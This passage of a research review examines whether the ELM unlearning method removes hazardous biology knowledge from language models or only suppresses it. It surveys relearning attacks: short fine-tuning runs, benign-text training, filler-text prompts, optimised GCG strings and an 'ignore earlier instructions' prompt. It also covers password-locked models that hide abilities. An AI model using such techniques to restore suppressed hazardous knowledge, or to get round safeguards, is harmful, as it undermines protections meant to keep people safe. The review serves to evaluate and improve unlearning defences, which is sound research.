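*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the rise after an attack is hard to compare between methods that start from different scores, so it compares saved versions with nearly equal scores before the attack. Rosati and colleagues did not match their models in this way. But ELM started lower than any other unlearned model in the comparison, so its score had the furthest to rise, and it still recovered first or joint first.

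The 1,020 training questions may have taught the model the biology it needed for the other 255, since some questions on a narrow subject are bound to overlap. The best check on this is the last row of the table, which shows a model that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. That model had little of this knowledge to uncover. At the highest learning rate, it needed 126 steps, compared with 20 for ELM. At the next rate down, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, while ELM passed 60% after about 23.

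If the training questions had been enough to teach the subject quickly, the filtered model should have kept up with ELM, especially since it started 20 points ahead. The comparison is rough because the filtered model differs from the Llama models in more than its training data, but a gap this wide is still good evidence that ELM's quick recovery drew on knowledge the model already had.

Rosati and colleagues had a reason to find weaknesses in earlier methods, because their paper introduces its own defence, SpecDef, which makes fine-tuning unstable. But Rosati also led the work on RepNoise, which fared no better in the comparison, failing within 30 to 40 steps at the four highest learning rates.

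### Why one attack reached 42% and another 71%

The results from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ by 29 points, but the two tests used different base models and different unlearning. Che and colleagues used adapters of much higher rank, and the smaller edit to Zephyr-7B may have been more durable.

That seems unlikely to be the main reason, though, because Hindi filler brought back a larger share of the lost score on Zephyr-7B than on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

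The attack settings are a better explanation. In Rosati and colleagues' results, ELM took six times as many steps to recover at the lowest learning rate as at the highest. An attacker who used the lowest rate and stopped after 30 steps could easily have concluded that ELM was robust.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can make an even bigger difference. The main comparison used AdamW, the standard choice. When Rosati and colleagues switched to Muon, a newer optimizer, the ELM model needed 316 steps at the highest of three learning rates. At the two lower rates, it had reached only 29% and 43% after 765 steps.

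*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a still clearer case, though it tested RMU and NPO, not ELM. With a basic optimizer, its attack recovered nothing from any method. But a reference model that had never seen the forgotten examples also failed to learn them from the attack data, so the attack was too weak to test anything. Recovery also depended on the choice of data, and a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text recovered much more than either alone. Gandikota and colleagues used only the forget set.

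Another difference is that Gandikota and colleagues report the result of one attack, while Che and colleagues report the highest score from many. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score. If all nine fine-tuning runs had been equally effective, chance would have made the best of them look about two points better than average on 1,273 questions. That explains only a small part of the 29-point gap, so the rest must come from real differences between the attacks or the models.

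The worst case is the right number to report when judging safety, because somebody who has downloaded the weights can try many settings and keep the best result. At 16 steps per attempt, this takes little compute. The 42% is best read as a lower limit on what fine-tuning can recover from the Zephyr model. Finding out how much higher the true figure is would require repeating the attack on that model at several learning rates, with the original Zephyr-7B as a control.

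### Larger models

ELM's most impressive results came from Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, but none of these three studies attacked either model. Gandikota and colleagues report their fine-tuning attack only for Zephyr-7B. Che and colleagues used only versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and warn that other models may behave differently. Rosati and colleagues also measured their step counts on models of about that size, and they probably reused the ELM model that Che and colleagues trained. The evidence that knowledge returns quickly after ELM is therefore strong for one 8-billion-parameter model but limited for others.

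Size alone does not seem to prevent this kind of attack. Rosati and colleagues found that as few as 70 steps, with an adapter on a single layer, could undo the safeguards of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. However, those safeguards were refusals rather than unlearning. The larger ELM models also lost more biology knowledge than the smaller ones, so an attack has more to restore. Running the same short fine-tuning on the ELM models and their untreated originals would be a simple way to test whether size makes a difference.

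## Does the knowledge return when the training text does not contain it?

Training on harmless text can bring erased knowledge back. Fine-tuning on ten samples of ordinary biology text restored most of the score that an RMU model had lost. A single training step on similar text probably reversed more than half of ELM's effect. Training on the erased subject may simply teach the facts again, so recovery after training on harmless text is better evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed.

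The simplest way to limit how much an attack can teach the model is to train on unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles. Researchers can also train on retain-set documents, which cover the same field without the hazardous material, or keep the run very short, which leaves little time to learn from any text. None of these methods fully rules out new learning. Wikipedia has articles on viruses, and ordinary biology papers share terms and some facts with hazardous ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, add that step counts have no reliable baseline, since nobody knows how many steps a model that had lost the knowledge would need to relearn it. They propose dividing the erased facts into two groups that give no clues to each other, then training on one group and testing on the other.

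### Ten samples of harmless biology

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three protected versions of Zephyr-7B on 5 to 1,000 samples from the forget set, the retain set or Wikipedia. The table shows some of the WMDP biology scores. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Protection on Zephyr-7B | Before the attack | Five forget-set samples | Ten retain-set samples | Share recovered with retain-set text |
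|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 80% |

With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models fully recovered the hazardous knowledge. Training on ten samples did little damage to the models, lowering their MMLU scores by less than 2 points.

The RMU model can't have learned much of what it regained from ten samples. Its score rose 31.7 points, which is about 400 more correct answers, or 40 per sample, and the retain set excludes the hazardous papers by design.

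The refusal-trained model is again the control. The attack recovered most of the knowledge this model was known to have, and it recovered even more from the RMU model. By this test, RMU hid the knowledge less securely than refusal training did.

Łucki and colleagues did not test ELM. Their results make it likely that training on harmless biology text would also restore hazardous knowledge in a model trained with ELM, but direct evidence has to come from other studies.

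### What harmless training did to ELM

Che and colleagues did include ELM. Their single-step run on 64 passages of harmless biology raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. They don't name the six in the text, but TAR can't be among them, because its best score under any tampering attack was only 8 points above its starting score. Of the other seven methods, only one failed to gain more than 25 points. ELM is unlikely to be that one, because it had the most to regain.

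A gain of 25 points is about 320 more correct answers, or five for each harmless passage. The model could hardly have learned that many answers from a single change to its weights.

The untreated Llama model's results are a second reason to doubt that the attacks taught much biology, even when they used the forget set. The most effective attack cut the ELM model's error rate from 76% to 29%, correcting about 62% of its errors. The untreated model got 30% of the questions wrong. If the attack had worked by teaching new answers, it should have corrected a similar share of those errors and added nearly 19 points. No tampering attack added more than about 1 point. The questions the untreated model missed are probably harder, which would explain a smaller gain, but hardly one this small.

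The Wikipedia run used the text least related to biology, but it is harder to interpret for ELM. The 71% reported for ELM is its highest score under any tampering attack, so it doesn't show how much Wikipedia text alone can restore. Wikipedia text was also ELM's retain set in this study, so the model had already been trained to behave normally on such text. Further training on it may do little to weaken the suppression, and a small rise after this run would not show that ELM resists unrelated text in general.

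Across all 65 models, the Wikipedia run tended to work better on models that were also vulnerable to prompt attacks. Its pattern of successes was more like that of gradient-free prompt attacks than that of the other fine-tuning runs. We would expect this if training on unrelated text loosens suppression in roughly the way a change of prompt does.

### The split-facts test

Suppose a developer makes a model forget the years of five events, including the founding of the World Health Organization. An attacker trains the model on the other four years, then asks whether the organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The four unrelated dates don't help answer this question, so a model that has lost the answer can only guess, however long the attacker trains it. If the model does much better than chance over many such questions, its weights must still contain the answers.

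Deeb and Roger also give a formal definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the answer completely if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here, I denotes mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. If the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from random variation in training. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as exact years.

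The test used three sets of facts the models had learned in their original training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. For each set, the attacker trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger did the unlearning with plain text and the attack with multiple-choice questions, so that an unlearning method could not succeed just by suppressing one format.

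The study tested RMU, Gradient Difference, and training on random incorrect answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. It set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. It did not test ELM. Training on incorrect answers resembles ELM in one respect, since both train the model to imitate new outputs without specifying how its internals should change.

They measured success as

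recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three collections. Since the original model gets the same training, the rate accounts for any benefit from practising multiple-choice questions.

This recovery rate counts correct guesses, unlike the share recovered used in earlier sections. A model that only guesses scores 25%, so if the original model scores 70% after the attack, the guessing model has a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 62%, or 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. That is still far more than the training facts could explain.

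Rosati and colleagues came closest to a split-facts test of ELM with an attack that trained on some WMDP biology questions and tested on others. But they used the ordinary benchmark, which Deeb and Roger consider unsuitable for this purpose because some questions draw on the same facts and others test skills. The comparison with a model trained on filtered data partly offsets this weakness. Repeating the ELM attack on the version of the benchmark with less overlap between questions would be a better test.

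The result also depends on how a model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays, taught them to a model by fine-tuning and then tried to erase them. Their results suggest that testing on facts added this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training. This applies to studies that use fictional authors, since researchers must first teach the model about those authors. Hazardous biology comes from the original training, so an unlearning method that is robust on fictional authors may still fail on WMDP.

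### Whether the test adds the missing information

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that an attack can add information to a model and appear to have recovered it. They tested this with TOFU, a common unlearning benchmark that contains biographies of fictional authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the biographies were written, so its training data could not have included them. After they fine-tuned it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly. The questions or biographies must contain patterns that help a model pick the right answer.

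Researchers who had first taught a model about the authors and then made it unlearn that information might have mistaken this rise for recovery. To guard against this mistake, researchers can run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. The adapted GCG attack on RMU used a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so the string can hold

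100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

By their estimate, specifying the correct answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

So the string is long enough, in principle, to contain the answers. But Łucki and colleagues optimised it on only six questions, so the search had little opportunity to encode answers to more than a thousand others, and most of the string's capacity could hold nothing useful.

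To show that an optimised string can do more than uncover suppressed knowledge, Feng and colleagues overtrained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the WMDP biology questions. They optimised a string on that model, then placed it before the questions when testing the original model, which had not undergone unlearning or been trained on the questions. The original model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the string injected knowledge, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the string helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Either way, the result weakens the case for treating every rise in score after an optimised prompt as a reversal of unlearning.

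This criticism affects some ELM results more than others. The adapted GCG results are open to it because that attack also uses an optimised string, but the Hindi filler is not, because nobody optimised it. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark's own questions, which could have taught the model patterns in the benchmark. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on research papers and Wikipedia articles, which contain no such questions. Their fine-tuning could have revived a tendency to choose the longest option, but it is unlikely to have taught it.

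Feng and colleagues also object that recovery depends on the test's answer format. After fine-tuning, their unlearned models recovered on the usual letter-based test but recovered less when scored by the probabilities of the full answers, especially the models unlearned with NPO. Under the adapted GCG attack, the RMU model scored 53.9% when it answered by letter but only 26.3% when it had to write its answer. Relearning also tended to take fewer samples when the attack data had the same format as the unlearning data.

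This is a serious limitation of the ELM evidence, because the scores after fine-tuning all come from multiple-choice questions. The scores are still evidence about whether ELM removed the knowledge. A model needs information to choose the right letter so often, and if the training text didn't supply it, it was still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues' version of the biology test, which never shows the options together, could be used to check how far the recovery extends beyond choosing letters.

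The critique slightly overstates one result. Feng and colleagues report that RMU recovers to 62.4% with five retain-set samples, but Łucki and colleagues obtained that figure with five samples from the forget set. Ten retain-set samples gave nearly the same result, 61.6%, so the critique's broader point about how little data the attack needs still holds.

### How common accidental return is

The teams above used harmless text to attack a model. A customer who fine-tunes a model to answer support emails might cause the same effect without intending to. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit for testing how well open-weight models resist both benign and adversarial modifications.

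In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to ordinary customer use. They made a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with three billion parameters, forget facts about celebrities. They then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. The models got none of the forgotten facts right before this fine-tuning and between 14% and 64% right afterwards, across six existing unlearning methods.

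Most of that rise may come from guessing. Random guessing on this test appears to score about 33%, so a model at 0% must be avoiding the correct answers. If the training only stopped this avoidance, the score would rise to around 33% without any knowledge returning. Ten of the 12 combinations of method and model ended at or below that level. The clear exception was Qwen after gradient ascent (which trains a model to make the forget set less probable), where the score recovered to 64%.

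When Yang and colleagues instead trained on a tenth of the forget set and tested the remaining facts, seven of the 12 combinations exceeded 33%. RMU on the Llama model, for example, reached 53%, compared with 14% after the ordinary instructions. Training on ordinary instructions can restore knowledge, but in this study it did so much less reliably than a deliberate attack.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Not All Change Is Damage*. Their defence reduced relearning by an average of 30.4 points after harmful fine-tuning and 9.9 points after benign fine-tuning. A defence cannot prevent more relearning than would occur without it, so benign fine-tuning must have raised the undefended models' scores by at least 9.9 points on average. The tests used celebrities and fictional authors, so the figures may not apply to biology.

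The form of the training text may matter more than its subject. BLUR, an earlier benchmark, had concluded that text closer to the forgotten subject restored more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of this pattern to the more relevant sets being larger and the models taking more training steps on them. When the models trained for the same number of steps on every set, most of the relevant text's advantage disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter novels, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters did.

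That comparison used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's wording matches the original model's answers. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing gibberish, so some of the rise in score could come from the model writing fluently again. A second experiment avoided this problem by counting an answer as recovered only if it contained a fictional author's exact full name.

For that experiment, the researchers made Llama-2-7B Chat forget ten authors. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. The researchers scored the similarity of two sentences as

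similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

The questions about other authors were worded more like the test questions, with an average similarity of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the forgotten authors. Training on the questions about other authors restored more names for all three unlearning methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). At one stage of gradient ascent, training on questions about the forgotten authors restored no names even after many steps, while training on questions about other authors restored some after a few. SCRUB suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but this training completely reversed its effect.

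If the same holds for ELM, customers who train on scientific papers, as a hospital or drug company could easily do, are the most likely to restore hazardous biology by accident, because ELM's forget set consists of excerpts from such papers. A model trained for support emails would be at lower risk. None of these studies tested ELM, but Che and colleagues' single step on harmless biology used this kind of scientific text.

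Researchers often report the highest score reached at any point in an attack, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* does. That is a suitable measure of the risk from a deliberate attacker, but it overstates the typical risk from customers, who stop training when the model does their task well. However, a customer may train for thousands of steps, far longer than most of these attacks, and nobody knows whether ELM's suppression would last that long.

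A test of whether hazardous knowledge returns by accident should also check that the model can still learn. Li, Tao and colleagues point out that a model may relearn little only because it has become bad at learning anything. A test of ELM would therefore fine-tune the model on several ordinary tasks and measure both how well it learns them and its WMDP score.

To guard against the knowledge returning by accident, a provider would have to test each fine-tuned model on the erased subject before serving it. Screening customers' training examples wouldn't help, because the examples are harmless. Customers are unlikely to notice the problem, since they have no reason to ask a support assistant about virology, but someone else using the assistant might ask.

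## Why might imitating a novice leave the knowledge in the weights?

ELM's training target comes from a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights contain the hazardous knowledge. The novice and expert prefixes change the copy's predictions but not its weights. Weights that contain the knowledge can therefore produce a novice's predictions, so a model could learn to match such predictions without losing the knowledge.

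The erase loss cannot tell the difference, because it depends on the weights θ only through the probabilities they produce on the training texts:

L(θ) = average over training texts X of CE(P_target(X), P_θ(X))

Two models that give the same probabilities on the training texts have the same loss, even if one no longer has the knowledge and the other has it but doesn't express it. The loss also doesn't constrain how the model responds to inputs unlike those texts, such as a question that follows a page of Hindi. The starting weights and the weight changes that lower the loss fastest determine which kind of model results. ELM starts from the original weights, and a change that blocks a whole subject is probably easier to find than one that deletes thousands of facts.

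That last step is the weakest. The form of the loss shows only that imitation doesn't have to remove knowledge. Only experiments can show whether training removes it in practice.

### What a novice prompt does inside a model

A model prompted to write as a novice might fail to retrieve the relevant facts, or might retrieve them but not express them. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied a similar question in chess, where skill is easy to measure. They used Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at 11 skill settings, from ratings below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones.

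Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy, and this hardly varied with the skill setting. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, separately for each concept. On new positions, best-move accuracy in the lowest skill band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest skill setting.

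The novice's bad moves thus came from activations that could support much better ones. This is good evidence about Maia-2, but it may not apply to language models. The chess probes detect features of a board that the model receives as input, whereas a language model has to recall a fact about a virus from its weights.

Language models often fail to feign ignorance convincingly when prompted to. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models a reading test and told them to answer as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader, who might make mistakes. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, while real pupils in grades four to six averaged 68.7%. The answers were in the texts, so the test measured reading more than recall. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) found that in most replies, open-weight models used information their characters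 couldn't have, even though most of the models correctly identified what the characters could perceive. Most of the proprietary models it tested kept to what their characters knew. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also reports that language models struggle to "unknow" things when they adopt a less educated persona.

A novice that still reveals some hazardous knowledge would be a serious problem for a method that copied its answers directly. It matters less for ELM, because ELM uses the ratio between the novice's and the expert's predictions and amplifies small differences.

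*DUET* shows that a model can keep most of the knowledge that a prompt suppresses. On questions about Harry Potter, a model scored 40.0 without a prefix and 4.5 with a prefix that suppressed the subject. When the researchers told the prefixed model to ignore earlier instructions, its score rose to 37.6.

Training can produce the same combination of weak outputs and hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. These models have the stronger ability by design. The comparison with ELM is imperfect because password training rewards a model for keeping the ability, and ELM's objective includes no such reward for hazardous knowledge.

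### Matching a model that never learned the subject

ELM's target is only a substitute for real ignorance, so a better target might remove more. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with the best target available. They trained an oracle, a model that never saw the material to be forgotten, and then trained a knowledgeable model to match the oracle's outputs. They built small models from scratch for two tasks:

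| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Knowledgeable model's training | 2 billion tokens, half Korean | About 100 million tokens, including ordinary English |
| Oracle's training | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, without multiplication or division |
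| Data in the relearning attack | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate each oracle. One started as the knowledgeable model, and the other had the same design but random weights. Training minimised the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the oracle's, on both the forget set and the retain set. The divergence fell close to zero, so both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle.

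The team then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates, keeping the attacker's best result at every checkpoint. The student that started as the knowledgeable model relearned the forgotten ability much faster than the oracle, while the one that started from random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed. This pattern held at every learning rate.

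All three models could learn from the attack data, so new learning alone cannot explain why one learned faster. The students also had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from the weights they started with. A model's ordinary outputs therefore don't show everything it has stored.

Lee and colleagues did not test ELM, but ELM's erase loss works in the same way. For a fixed target p and a model's probabilities q,

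KL(p‖q) = CE(p, q) − H(p)

Minimising ELM's cross-entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence to its target, because the two differ only by the target's entropy, H(p), which doesn't depend on the model. ELM also starts from the knowledgeable model, but its training is far less thorough. It adjusts a few layers using several thousand short passages, whereas the student in the language experiment could change all its weights during a full pass through the pretraining data. If close imitation of a real oracle leaves an ability easy to restore, we would expect looser imitation of a pretended novice to do so too.

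There are two reasons for caution. First, ELM's extreme exponent can produce a target far from anything an oracle would write, and training a model to reach it might damage more of the stored knowledge. Second, Korean and multiplication are broad abilities, while hazardous biology consists largely of particular facts. A model might keep reusable parts of a language, such as its representations of common words, more easily than it keeps isolated facts. Deeb and Roger's split-facts test reduces the second concern because unlearned facts came back there too, though the test used methods other than ELM.

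### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

The random-weight student suggests a way to remove knowledge without an oracle. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to the knowledgeable model, then distilled it by training a randomly initialised network to match the unlearned model. They used three unlearning methods: RMU, Gradient Difference, and maximum entropy, which trains a model to give every possible next token equal probability on the forget set.

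In all three cases, the fresh network relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The fresh network can learn only from the unlearned model's outputs, so suppressed knowledge doesn't pass to it.

However, the initial suppression has to be good. In the arithmetic test, maximum entropy lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3% and left accuracy on addition and subtraction at about 80%. RMU left multiplication and division at 6.8% and addition and subtraction at 62%, and the network that copied the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the one that copied the maximum entropy model.

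Full distillation takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained each fresh network for as many steps as the original model. But the method needs less labelling than filtering does, because the unlearning step needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a decision about every document.

To reduce the computing cost, they developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

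θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. At α = 0 the weights stay the same, and at α = 1 with β = 1 the network is completely random. Damaging the weights more slowed relearning but made repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. With α = 0.6, repair used about 35% of the pretraining data in the language test and 20% in the arithmetic test.

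The method was less successful on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but could afford only 300 million tokens for the repair, or 0.015% as many. This was too little to mend heavy damage:

| Weight replaced (α) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

They therefore used α = 0.25. UNDO made both biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore than RMU or maximum entropy alone did, but it lowered MMLU by about 5 points. Other robust methods offered a similar balance between safety and general ability. UNDO's large advantage in the small experiments has not yet been shown in a model of realistic size.

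An ELM model might also be a poor teacher for a fresh network. It scores low on plain questions but much higher when unrelated text comes before them, so its outputs still reveal the knowledge in some contexts. Distillation text includes long web pages and encyclopedia articles, where a technical passage often follows several paragraphs on something else. If the ELM model predicts expert terms there, the fresh network could learn them. Anyone distilling an ELM model should first check its predictions deep inside long documents.

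### The size of the edit

Another explanation for the quick recovery is that ELM changes very little. If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, and B and A are the two thin matrices of its rank-4 adapter, the adapter has

4 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 32,768 numbers

while W has about 16.8 million, so the adapter is 0.2% of its size. The edited matrix is W + BA, which still contains the whole of W. Its output for an input x changes only if Ax is not zero, and A detects just four of the 4,096 possible directions. Most layers have no adapter at all, so any facts stored in them are untouched.

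This makes reversal plausible, since fine-tuning only has to counteract a few directions in each edited matrix. But a small edit can also remove information for good. Suppose a matrix stores facts as pairs of a cue k and an answer v, with cues at right angles to one another and of length 1:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Feeding in the cue k₁ gives the answer v₁. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ, a rank-1 change, deletes that fact completely and leaves the others intact.

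In this idealised memory, a rank-4 edit can delete at most four unrelated facts per matrix. The released Zephyr-7B adapter is about the right size to cover all seven weight matrices in each of four layers, which would allow at most 28 × 4, or 112, deletions. After ELM, Zephyr-7B answered about 440 fewer questions correctly on the biology test alone. The comparison is rough, because real networks store facts less neatly and many questions may depend on the same few terms, but it suggests that such an edit is better suited to blocking something the questions share than to deleting their answers one by one.

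Fine-tuning fully restored the hazardous knowledge in the Llama-3-8B-Instruct version of ELM, even though its adapters had a higher rank of 64, with 16 times as many numbers per matrix. In the oracle experiment, training could change every weight in the student model, but the student still relearned quickly. A small number of adjustable weights therefore can't be the whole explanation.

*Distance Is Not Enough* gives further examples of methods that change weights throughout the network. It measured extraction strength, which rises as a model reproduces more of the forgotten text, in a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned about fictional authors. These results come from fine-tuning on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text:

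| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | Distance moved by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.401 | 0.88 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.123 | 0.441 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.331 | 0.75 |

Although the three methods in the table changed every weight, the changes were tiny. Pruning methods in the same study, which set selected weights to zero, moved the model by a distance of more than 80. The results for the three methods therefore don't rule out an explanation based on total distance.

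Siddiqui and colleagues had argued that moving a model further from its original weights makes relearning harder. *Distance Is Not Enough* found only a weak relationship across 30 usable models, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and recovery. The correlation weakened to −0.10 when the researchers left out their own pruning method. A measure of which weights had moved correlated much more strongly with recovery, with corresponding values of −0.78 and −0.74. This measure gives a high score to edits concentrated on weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

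The location of an edit should matter because, in a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is multiplied by the activation that feeds into it. If that activation is zero on retain-set text, training on such text cannot change the weight, and an edit made there will survive. This protection weakens when an attacker also has forget-set text, which activates those inputs again.

A direct test for ELM would be to run the same fine-tuning attack on the low-rank Zephyr-7B model and the version with fully trained layers. Gandikota and colleagues made both but report a fine-tuning attack only on the low-rank one. The other version had lost much more general ability, and that damage could also explain any slower recovery of the hazardous knowledge.

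### Networks small enough to inspect

In a large model, researchers have to infer what the weights contain from how the model behaves. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using two-layer networks simple enough to read directly. They trained each network on a logical formula such as

(x₁ and x₂ and x₃ and x₄) or (x₅ and x₆ and x₇ and x₈)

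The network receives a list of true and false values and has to detect whether they satisfy any bracketed clause. Each clause represents a concept. In the first layer, some neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, while others suppress false positives, so a researcher can see where the network stores each clause.

Kodama and colleagues erased clauses with gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy to strengthen the clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original. In the distillation runs, the randomly initialised student never saw the clause. The team chose settings that drove detection of the erased clause to zero in a test case, then counted how many epochs of fine-tuning it took for detection to return to 80%:

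| Method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained only on other clauses | Difference in weight direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37, but 54% of runs failed | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 | 14, but 17% of runs failed | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | All runs failed | 0.99–1.01 |

The last column compares the stored clause before and after erasure. A value of 0 means the weights point in the same direction, and 1 means they are unrelated. Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause almost intact in the weights, even though the networks had stopped detecting it. Training on other clauses, which shared no variables with the erased one, often made the networks detect it again.

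Kodama and colleagues also tested whether recovery was random drift or a reversal of the erasure. They took the change in a clause's weights during recovery and measured what fraction of its length lay along the line of the original erasure. After task-vector erasure, the fraction was usually above 0.95, far too high for random drift. After gradient ascent, it ranged from about 0.7 to 1.

The fraction was nearly as high for clauses the team had never tried to erase, so this doesn't show that fine-tuning specifically targeted the erased clause. If erasure weakened all of a clause's weights together and training strengthens them together, the two changes will lie along the same line. General strengthening could therefore explain much of the recovery, though it would restore the clause only because the clause's pattern had survived.

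The distilled networks also failed to relearn the erased clause when trained on a mixture of all clauses. An ordinary network can learn such a mixture from scratch, so the recovery training may have been too weak to show how durable distillation's effect is. Its learning rate was 50 times lower than the one used for distillation.

The study shows that a network can lose a behaviour completely while its weights still visibly encode it. It doesn't establish how often this happens in large language models, because its networks had two layers and at most 64 input variables, and a clause is much more sharply defined than virology. Kodama and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and they didn't test an ELM-like method that matches altered outputs from the original weights. Their results are most useful alongside the oracle experiment, which found the same contrast between edited and fresh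 networks in models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Evidence that would overturn the argument

The argument would fail for ELM if training the model to match the target also destroyed the facts in its weights. An ELM model should then relearn hazardous biology no faster than a comparable model that never learned it. Unrelated prompts shouldn't raise its score much, except by restoring test-taking shortcuts.

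The available results suggest that the knowledge stays in the weights. Hindi filler restored much of the score without changing any weights, and ELM recovered much faster under fine-tuning than a model trained on filtered data. But that comparison used different base models. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one with hazardous biology in its training data and one without, then apply ELM to the first and attack both. It would also show whether ELM removes some facts and suppresses others, which an average score can hide.

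Whether the knowledge stays in the weights may also depend on the model's size. Larger models keep writing normally after ELM without fluency training, which Gandikota and colleagues attribute to more precise internal classifiers. That precision could help a large model separate hazardous facts and lose them, or it could help the model recognise the subject and block it more cleanly while leaving the facts in the weights. Either could explain better scores before an attack.

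### When hidden knowledge may be acceptable

When customers can only use a model through a service, one that never expresses a fact under any realistic prompt helps them no more than one that lacks the fact. For example, the oracle-matched student relearned quickly, but a user who could only send it ordinary text would have had almost no way to distinguish it from the oracle.

Training a model to match prompted outputs can also be safer than adding the prompt at run time, because the trained model has no prompt for a user to override. In *DUET*, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions restored nearly all of the prompted model's score, but raised the trained model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. This is a modest test, because the trained model had no earlier instructions to ignore.

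It is hard to establish that no realistic prompt can recover the knowledge. Even thousands of failures with randomly chosen prompts would prove little, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. ELM withstood its developers' prompt attacks but later failed against attacks using filler text and already solved biology questions, which required no access to the weights. A provider serving an ELM model could still add filters and monitoring, so ELM might be safe enough as one layer of protection. Gandikota and colleagues warn that erasure could create "a false sense of security" if their tests miss harmful knowledge, and say that unlearning shouldn't be the only safeguard.

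## Do later methods that learn from a prompted copy of the model hold up better?

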